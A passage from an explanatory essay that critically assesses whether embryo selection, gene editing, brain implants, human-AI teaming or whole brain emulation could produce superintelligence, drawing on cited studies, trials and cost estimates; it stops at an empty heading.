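Companies sell the service anyway. *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos* (Treff, Eccles and colleagues, 2019) described the first clinical use of polygenic screening, in which Genomic Prediction, a company that Hsu co-founded, screened embryos for disease risk. Nucleus Genomics now offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

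Nucleus Genomics's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If this is the gap between the best and worst embryos, the gain over an average one is about 7 points, and the score would need an R² of about 0.19 between siblings, which is ambitious. If it is the gap between the best and the average, R² would have to be about 0.77, which is not believable because the score would have to predict nearly all of the heritable variation in IQ.

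Professional societies have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready, and clinics don't offer it as standard care, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026). *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), a study of breast cancer scores, found that embryos from the same couple usually differed only modestly. Its findings do not support using such screening on its own.

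Laws on embryo selection vary by country. According to a 2019 review by Karavani and colleagues, the United States did not regulate what clinics could test embryos for, while much of Europe allowed testing only for a high risk of a serious condition. China and Israel did not permit selection for traits.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

A single round of selection can use only the differences between one couple's embryos. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered iterated embryo selection, which would fit several generations into a few years. Laboratory staff would

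1. test a number of embryos and select the best;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat the process until large changes had built up.

Only embryos from the last round would become children. If every round added as much as the first, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 115 IQ points in about five years, using a genetic score with an R² of 0.50. With an R² of 0.10, they would add 52 points, for an IQ of 152 if the donors were average. About one person in 4,000 already has an IQ that high, so ten rounds would take people beyond the present range only with better genetic scores, exceptional donors or more embryos to choose from.

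The real gains would be smaller than these, because selection reduces the genetic differences it depends on. Breeding from a few related embryos also brings together harmful recessive variants, which cause damage when a child inherits two copies. The laboratory could avoid this by starting with many donors, but the children would then be less closely related to the couple who raised them.

The scores might also become less reliable. Many of the variants they use are only markers, which predict a trait because people tend to inherit them together with other variants that affect it. Each round of reproduction shuffles DNA and weakens some of these links. Nobody would grow up between rounds, so researchers could not check whether higher scores still predicted greater intelligence.

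The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have made steady progress, mostly in mice and rats. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. A clinic could also use these eggs and sperm without repeated selection, to give one couple hundreds of embryos. According to the table, choosing from 1,000 embryos with an R² of 0.10 would gain about 11 points.

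### Editing many variants

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it wouldn't depend on what the parents passed on. The notes *embryo editing*, which use data from 2015, put the largest known effect of a single variant at about half an IQ point. One successful edit could therefore gain about as much as embryo selection did after the losses in IVF. Hsu estimates that about 40 variants separate people one standard deviation apart, so 40 successful edits might add 15 points.

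However, to use gene editing, researchers need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A marker that is only correlated with intelligence is good enough for prediction, but changing it does nothing if the cause is a neighbouring variant. Each edit may also alter the wrong part of the genome or damage the cell, and current methods can make only a few different edits in one embryo.

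*Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) calls editing many genetic variants at once speculative, but cites predictions that it will become feasible within three decades. Its calculations suggest that changing relatively few variants could greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia.

Commercial work targets simpler problems. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up founded by Cathy Tie, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Such diseases often come from a single faulty gene, so success would still leave researchers far from editing hundreds of variants to raise intelligence.

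Editing embryos faces higher legal barriers than screening them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. In late 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and renewed the ban in later budgets.

### Hsu's case for minds beyond von Neumann

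Hsu argues that human genes could produce people as far beyond John von Neumann in intelligence as he was beyond an ordinary person. Many of von Neumann's colleagues considered him the quickest mind they had ever met.

His argument assumes that many variants affect intelligence and that their effects roughly add up. With N variants, one SD corresponds to about √N extra favourable versions, or 100 if N is 10,000. Von Neumann might have been six SDs above average, with about 600 extra favourable versions. Someone with nearly all of them would be about 100 SDs above average. Ordinary reproduction would almost never produce such a genome, so the fact that no such person has lived isn't evidence against his argument.

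The figure of 100 SDs is too high even on Hsu's assumptions. It is based on the good and bad versions of each variant being about equally common, but in his more detailed model the bad ones have a frequency of 10%. An average person then has only about 1,000 bad versions, and removing 33 of them adds about one SD, so removing them all would add about 30 SDs, which would still put that person far beyond von Neumann.

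The more serious doubt is whether the effects would keep adding up. Hsu gives a good reason why they seem to add up among ordinary people. If the harmful versions are rare, any particular two seldom occur in the same person, so interactions between them account for little of the difference between people. But nearly everyone in his model carries 900 to 1,100 harmful versions. A person with none would be about ten times as far from the average as someone at the edge of that range, and we can't learn from data on living people how such a brain would work.

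The best evidence for Hsu's view comes from breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by about 32 of the original population's standard deviations. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, while wild chickens lay about one a month. These results show that selection can take a trait far beyond its natural range without running out of useful variation. But in each generation, breeders measured the oil or counted the eggs and bred only from plants and animals that had survived and done well, a test that iterated embryo selection and mass editing would both skip.

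Karavani and colleagues note that breeding also caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and in chickens raised for meat. Many genetic variants affect more than one trait. Those associated with higher IQ are also associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, but a lower risk of most other psychiatric disorders. These side effects would probably be small after a gain of 3 IQ points, but nobody knows what they would be after a gain of 100.

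A failed experiment would harm a child who could not have consented and who might pass the changes on to their own children. Inequality is a problem even if the methods work. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. The surveys in the encyclopedia entry found that only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but rose sharply afterwards.

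Hsu's own forecast is another reason for caution. In 2014 he said that within ten years researchers would be able to predict height and cognitive ability from people's genes, and that they would need data from about a million people for cognitive ability. By 2019, genetic scores predicted about a quarter of the variation in height but only about 5% of the variation in IQ. Hsu may be right that much more intelligent people are genetically possible, but he has not shown that anyone could safely create them.

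### Waiting for the children to grow up

All these methods require waiting for children to grow up, a delay that machines don't have. A child born in 2028 will be 25 in 2053, and even the cautious LEAP experts put the chance that AGI will exist by then above 40%. That child could benefit only from ordinary embryo selection, which would probably add a few IQ points at most.

The stronger methods would take longer. If the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm comes in 2033, and a laboratory starts ten rounds of selection straight away, the first child could be born in about 2039 and turn 25 in 2064. This schedule is optimistic because it leaves no time to check the health of earlier children. If editing many variants becomes possible only in 2055, at the end of the three decades, the first people to benefit will turn 25 in 2080.

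Some of these people might do important work before they were 25, but they would still need about two decades to grow up and be educated. If an intelligence explosion depended on each generation improving its children, each step would therefore take 20 years or more, compared with months in the faster models of AI research. Enhanced children born from now on are unlikely to reach adulthood in time to affect how people build the first AGI, unless governments slow AI so that human enhancement can come first, as some writers propose.

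### Superintelligence or a very able human?

Five extra IQ points would not make someone superintelligent, but small gains could matter if everyone had them. Raising the average from 100 to 105 would nearly triple the number of people above 145. Hsu cites a long-term study of gifted children in which those who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 13 later achieved more in science and scholarship than others in the top 1 per cent. But a general rise would require nearly all parents to use IVF, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that more than about 10 per cent of the US population will ever do so.

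Iterated selection or mass editing might produce a person more able than anyone who has ever lived, which would be greater-than-human intelligence by Chalmers's standard. Superintelligence requires much more, and IQ is a poor guide to whether a mind has reached it. Ten ideal rounds of selection would give an IQ of 215, a score expected in about one person in a hundred trillion. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so no test could be calibrated at that level, and we can't infer from the score what such a person could do.

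Enhanced people would still think with neurons, which are far slower than electronic components. They would still need sleep, and nobody could copy a trained adult the way we copy a program. A person a few standard deviations beyond von Neumann would therefore most likely be an extraordinary human, who could make discoveries that others could not but could usually explain them afterwards.

*SRG 4*, another instalment of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Millions of such people working together could meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, even if none of them was individually superintelligent.

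## Could brain implants or close work with computers make people superintelligent?

Unlike embryo selection and gene editing, brain implants and close work with computers could amplify the intelligence of people who are already adults.

Vinge argued for amplifying human intelligence because evolution has already done the hardest work. He assumed that engineers could build a machine mind only after working out what human minds are. Machine learning has weakened this argument, because developers trained today's AI systems without understanding how people think, whereas anyone who wants to extend a brain from the inside has to understand the part they connect to.

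Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he forecast that in the 2030s microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer involved in language and abstract thought, to cloud computers. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which made new kinds of thinking possible. He expects human intelligence to increase a millionfold by 2045. Nobody has built such robots. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up working on a brain interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

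### From electrodes to words

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. The communication implants now in trials mainly read signals. When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse that an electrode can detect if it is close enough.

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. As Vance describes in *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. When he thinks about where a cursor should go, software translates the activity of neurons near the electrodes into movement of the cursor.

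Decoding speech takes more steps. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, worked with a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to say something,

1. the electrodes record the activity of neurons around them;
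2. every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting;
3. a language model finds the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000;
4. the words appear on a screen, and the computer can read them out in a copy of the voice he had before his illness.

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right straight away. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the software got over 99 per cent of words right when he voiced the sentences, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them, which tired him less, he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy.

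### Trials in 2026

Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, which it needs before it can apply to sell the device. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a keyboard, and that the company aims to reach 140, a conversational speed.

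Synchron's implant doesn't require opening the skull. It is a stent, a mesh tube that doctors pass up through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. It records through the vessel wall, which limits the detail it can pick up. On 12 November Synchron stopped enrolling patients in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead that connects the stent to the electronics. The company had found no safety problem and the FDA had not ordered the pause, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Neuralink also had hardware trouble when most of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place within weeks, though better software later made up for the lost signals.

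A third company, Paradromics, announced in September that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had talked to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself.

| Group | People with the implant | Electrodes | What users have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 | 1,024 | Typed up to 40 words a minute |
| Synchron, first generation | 10 | 16 | Clicked and chose from menus |
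| Paradromics | First participant reported in September 2026 | 421 | Held live conversations |
| Card and colleagues | 1 | 256 | Spoke at 56 words a minute |

More electrodes do not guarantee faster communication. The fastest user in the table has a quarter as many electrodes as Neuralink's participants, but his are in the brain's speech area, and speaking is faster than typing. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes another academic trial, in which two people typed by attempting to move their fingers, and one reached 22 words a minute. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) puts that participant's word error rate at 1.6 per cent, about the same as for able-bodied typists.

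### Restoring abilities and adding new ones

All these trials aim to restore something lost to illness or injury. The official title of Neuralink's speech trial, which runs until October 2028, gives its purpose as "Communication Restoration", according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. Seven people have joined a Neuralink trial at University College London Hospitals, and its lead surgeon spoke of returning autonomy to people with severe paralysis, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

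The results are impressive because the participants had lost so much. Communicating at fifty-six words a minute transforms the life of a man who cannot otherwise make himself understood, but most people speak more than twice as fast. To find out whether implants raise intelligence, researchers would have to give them to healthy volunteers and compare those volunteers with people using the same software on an ordinary screen. Brain surgery for such a trial would be hard to justify while the likely benefit is so small.

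Some companies intend to enhance healthy people. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, raised about $250 million in a seed round, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability". TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* reports that the company wants to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, reach deep into the brain with ultrasound and avoid implants in brain tissue. A safe device that needs no surgery would at least make trials in healthy people possible. However, OpenAI's announcement of its investment described plans and gave no results.

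### Ten bits per second

Even a perfect link might do little for a healthy person. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in the journal *Neuron*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text contains only about one bit per letter, because readers can often guess what comes next, so at five letters to a word

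bits per second ≈ words per minute × 5 ÷ 60

A fast typist at 120 words a minute therefore produces 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for very different activities, including expert video gaming and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. But the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. The brain discards nearly all of this, and Zheng and Meister regard the reason as an open problem.

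By the same formula, Card and colleagues' participant communicates at about 5 bits per second, and Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute corresponds to about 12. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded in 2024, Musk predicted links of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. Zheng and Meister think that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone.

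Hardware can already carry more than that. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports over 200 bits per second, a figure the company got by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from their brain activity. The test measured how much information the device can transmit, but it didn't show that a person could think of things to say at that rate.

A faster link between brain and computer adds little if thinking takes up most of the time. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of the working day typing and clicking, and the rest reading and thinking. An implant that eliminated the typing and clicking would make the engineer 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. That would be valuable, but far short of Kurzweil's millionfold increase.

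Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in 2025 that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious work of controlling the body, such as keeping one's balance or handling an object. Their objection is fair for the brain as a whole, but an enhanced scientist would need a greater capacity for deliberate thought, which Zheng and Meister's examples measure best.

### Could an implant bypass the bottleneck?

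An implant might help if it changed thinking itself, for example by enlarging the small number of items a person can hold in mind at once, or by letting someone recall a stored fact as easily as a childhood memory. The nearest evidence comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the activity there when patients memorised pictures successfully, then stimulated the region with similar patterns. Recall improved by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may again have partly restored what patients had lost. It also strengthened a process the brain already had, which is much easier than connecting the brain to an outside store.

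To add such a store, engineers would have to know how a particular brain represents knowledge. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that brains have no standard format, because each one develops its own. The implants also reach very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture no more than 0.001 per cent of it, while thoughts are spread across the whole brain. Aleph is developing a rival technology, but its point about coverage holds for all the implants in the table.

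Vinge saw this difficulty in 1993. He thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and placed a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be even harder. He suggested this might work if the electrodes were present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. If he was right, the most powerful implants would go to unborn children, and this route, like the genetic one, would be delayed by two decades or more.

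Linking brains directly might also produce something greater than either person. The two halves of every human brain show that a wide enough connection can make one mind out of two partly independent systems. But the halves develop together, and about 200 million nerve fibres join them, roughly 200,000 times the number of electrodes in a Neuralink implant. Experiments with separate people have achieved far less. In 2019 Linxing Jiang and colleagues linked three people who played a game like Tetris. Two watched the screen and decided whether to rotate a block. The third, who couldn't see where the block had to fit, received each decision, a single yes or no, through a magnetic pulse that produced a flash of light in the brain. The groups were right 81 per cent of the time.

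A more practical proposal is to let AI fill in what the link cannot carry. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines looking at a graph in 2027 while wearing a headband. A model detects a vague feeling of confusion, works out that the labels are unclear and tells an AI agent to fix them. This could work at 10 bits per second, because a short instruction can start hours of work. But the less the person specifies, the more of the thinking the AI does, as also happens when people use AI through a keyboard.

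### Mixed teams in chess

People already work closely with computers without implants, and chess has the longest record of it. Vinge proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before, played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998 against Veselin Topalov, with each man using a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines made up for much of the difference between the two players.

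In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and programs to compete. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. They were good at deciding which positions each program should examine and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that weak players with computers and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, or strong players with computers and a worse process.

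This advantage did not last, because chess programs improved until people could rarely correct them. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, the leading players now draw nearly all their games. A human partner may still help a little with strategy, but the superhuman play comes from the program.

People can learn some of a machine's skill. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters using example positions. All four then did better on similar positions without help. Such teaching raises a person's own ability, but only as far as a human brain can learn what the machine has found.

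### When a person and an AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

Adding the AI helped when people were better than it at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Pairs also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, though few of the experiments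 involved creative work.

A weaker partner does harm by overruling too many right answers. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 per cent of the time, giving nine right answers for every wrong one. A person who sometimes overrules it increases the number of right answers only if more than half of the answers they overrule are wrong. They must therefore be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. As the AI becomes more accurate, people need to get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

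The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023, so most involved AI systems much weaker than today's. Newer studies found the same problem with language models. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who had GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses and doctors with only conventional resources scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group. The people using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

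Training and better software might reduce such losses. The teams also have an advantage wherever people are still the stronger partner, as they were on Epoch AI's office tasks. But as AI improves, it will become the stronger partner on more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues' evidence suggests that the human will then lower the result more often than raise it.

### Who is the superintelligent party?

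If a person and an AI together surpass every unaided human, the credit could go to the person, the AI or the pair. In 1998 Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it as others rely on memory. On that view, a person and an AI they always had at hand might count as one greatly enlarged mind, even without an implant.

A more informative test is how much worse the team would do without each member. In 2005, Cramton and Stephen's computers would have played worse without them, so the people and computers together were stronger than either alone. In today's correspondence chess, removing the person would change little. Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis still looks like a partnership, since both contributed important ideas.

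An implant would not change the result of this test. If an AI can do the work equally well for a stranger at a keyboard, connecting it to someone's motor cortex gives that person quicker access to a superintelligence but does not make them superintelligent. The person might still choose the goals and be able to stop the work, in which case they would direct events through their authority, as a head of government does with expert advisers.

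Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, because people would take part in the change themselves, but he ended up unsure. He thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. One of his reviewers also warned that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". The worry about an elite applies even if the intelligence belongs entirely to the machine, since a few people with sole control of it could dominate everyone else.

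## Could a copied human brain become a superintelligence?

Whole brain emulation would move a person's thinking to a computer, whereas a person with an implant still thinks with neurons. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain, build a software model of it and run the model, which should behave as that person would. If this worked, they would have an educated adult mind without waiting for it to grow up.

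### Scanning, interpreting and running a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on a workshop in Oxford, divided the work into three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice finely enough to show details of 5 nanometres.
2. Interpretation. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimates how each part behaves.
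3. Simulation. A computer calculates the state of every neuron from one moment to the next and connects the model to a real or virtual body.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, if they had a complete inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Similarly, programmers already run old software on new computers by reproducing what the old processor did, without modelling the electric currents inside it.

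Copying a brain onto a computer works only if there is some level of detail below which nothing affects behaviour, and there may not be one. Most of the workshop's participants put that level somewhere between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each cell. If the movements of individual molecules matter, there may be no realistic computer powerful enough to run the copy.

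An emulation must also get its results the same way the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

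One of the simplest models of a firing neuron is

τ dV/dt = −V + input

Here V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, and τ sets how quickly that voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, V returns to zero, and every neuron it connects to receives a jolt of size w. The jolt is positive if the synapse is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. To emulate a brain even at this crude level, researchers need τ and the threshold for every neuron and w for every synapse.

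### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons receive each signal but gives only a rough idea of the signal's strength. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Forty years later, models can reproduce its basic crawling, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) describes what electron microscope images of a brain leave out. The images show the size and shape of a synapse, which in some types of neuron predict a substantial part of its strength. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some are silent, because their behaviour depends on which receptor proteins they contain and how these are arranged. Chemicals that spread through the tissue also change how whole circuits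 respond, and an image of dead tissue does not show what state those chemicals had put the brain in.

Researchers could try to work out the missing numbers from recordings of a living brain, but many different sets of numbers can produce the same activity. The recordings are also incomplete. The best ones capture about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, and about a million of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

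Kording and colleagues therefore propose measuring how individual synapses and cells respond, imaging the same pieces of tissue in molecular detail, and training a model to predict the responses from the images. Researchers could then apply the model to brains whose activity they had never recorded, but the training data do not yet exist. Kording and colleagues suggest testing the approach first on the retina because scientists understand its inputs and outputs well, and they accept that the programme would not be viable if it failed there.

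Learning is even harder to emulate because it changes the strength of synapses over hours and days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made many of the estimates with Anthropic's Claude, treats learning as the critical uncertainty. To discover the rules that govern these changes, researchers would have to follow the same synapses for days, but the methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue. Without the rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. With slightly wrong rules, it might drift away from the original person, much as long-term drug use can alter someone's moods and personality.

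### What researchers have built so far

The largest success in brain mapping is the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped the whole brain of an adult female, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes a second map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of one male.

In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the female's wiring, using simple neurons like the one in the equation. Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer* how the group fed simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model did not learn, fly or court a mate.

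In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. Its video shows a fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off virtual dust and then eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how this worked. Every 15 milliseconds, software read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turned it into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a walking fly, moved the legs. The company's head appeared to confirm online that they had uploaded a fly, which is a stronger claim than the written account makes.

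In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation objects that such a body could make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. That is a fair criticism of the video as evidence. A better test would compare activity in the model with activity in a living fly, as the Berkeley group had done for feeding.

In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. The MICrONS project imaged a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. Software traced the neurons, and people have checked its work for only a small fraction of them. In a similar piece of human cortex, people have fully corrected the tracings of 104 neurons out of about 16,000.

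### From a fly to a human

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,230 times as many as a mouse. If the cost of mapping rises in proportion to the number of neurons, the totals are as follows:

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Mapping at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Mapping at $1.43 a neuron | $200,000 | $100 million | $123 billion |
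| Graphics chips (GPUs) to run simple neurons | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |

Recent connectome work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 a neuron. Schons thinks a lower price per neuron is now within reach, which would allow a mouse connectome to be completed in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that checking the tracing alone would cost at least $7 billion.

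Three advances changed Schons's mind. Researchers can use a gel to swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. They can use protein labels to give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to follow. AI now does much of the checking. Experts spent about 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the human sample, and at that rate a whole human brain would have taken 300 billion hours.

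Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. The 2026 memo estimates that imaging a human brain would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, but only about $4 billion by combining swollen tissue with faster light microscopes, which nobody has yet done. The job would take a year with 16,000 of these light microscopes. These figures cover only the map, not the experiments needed to find out how synapses behave and change, which the memo estimates would cost between $100 million and $10 billion.

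Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 GPUs to run a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But the model did not copy any real person's brain. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses.

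Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), and will train it on data that scientists expect to spend five years collecting. Critics question whether the twin is feasible or useful. A model trained this way could be valuable to medicine without being an emulation, if it learned to predict the brain's activity through a different process from the one the brain uses.

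### Faster, copied and edited

A perfect emulation of an average person would have average intelligence. It would exceed the human level only if somebody ran it faster, copied it or changed it.

At a thousand times normal speed, an emulation would experience nearly three years in one calendar day. A colleague who took a minute to answer a question would seem to take 17 hours, and a month-long laboratory experiment would seem to last 82 years. The emulation would therefore gain most in work that needs only thought, such as mathematics or programming, and least in work that required waiting for people or physical experiments.

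Today's hardware is nowhere near this. The Fudan model ran 120 times slower than a brain, so it would take four months to simulate one day of experience. The 2026 memo estimates that a fairly realistic emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips. If a thousandfold speed-up took a thousand times as many chips, the middle estimate would rise from 20,000 to 20 million, half of the world's stock that the memo forecasts for the end of 2026. The chips would also have to exchange signals a thousand times faster. A millisecond of brain time would last a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres.

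Speed also cannot supply an ability that a mind lacks. Vinge's dog, sped up a thousandfold, would gain nearly three years of experience a day and still never understand algebra. A fast human mind would have better prospects, since people can write down what they learn, build on it and invent tools to help them think. It might do centuries of good research in a few months. But if some ideas are as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs, people would not grasp them just by having more time. An emulation that could not form memories would gain almost nothing from extra time, because it could not build on what it had thought a minute earlier.

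After scanning one physicist's brain, a company could run a hundred fully trained copies without paying to educate each one. The copies could divide a problem among themselves and might eventually form a collective superintelligence. There would be few emulations at first, since on the memo's middle estimate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 2,000, fewer people than many universities employ. Copies of one person would also start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they would be worse than a varied group at catching one another's mistakes.

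Of the three methods, only editing might give the mind abilities no human has. Engineers might, for example, enlarge its working memory or add new brain regions. A great attraction of emulation is that engineers might be able to copy a brain without understanding it, but then they may not know how to improve the copy. They could still experiment much faster than with living people, because they could test each change and restore a saved copy if it did harm. If emulations are conscious, though, each failed experiment might hurt one.

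### Would the copy be the same person?

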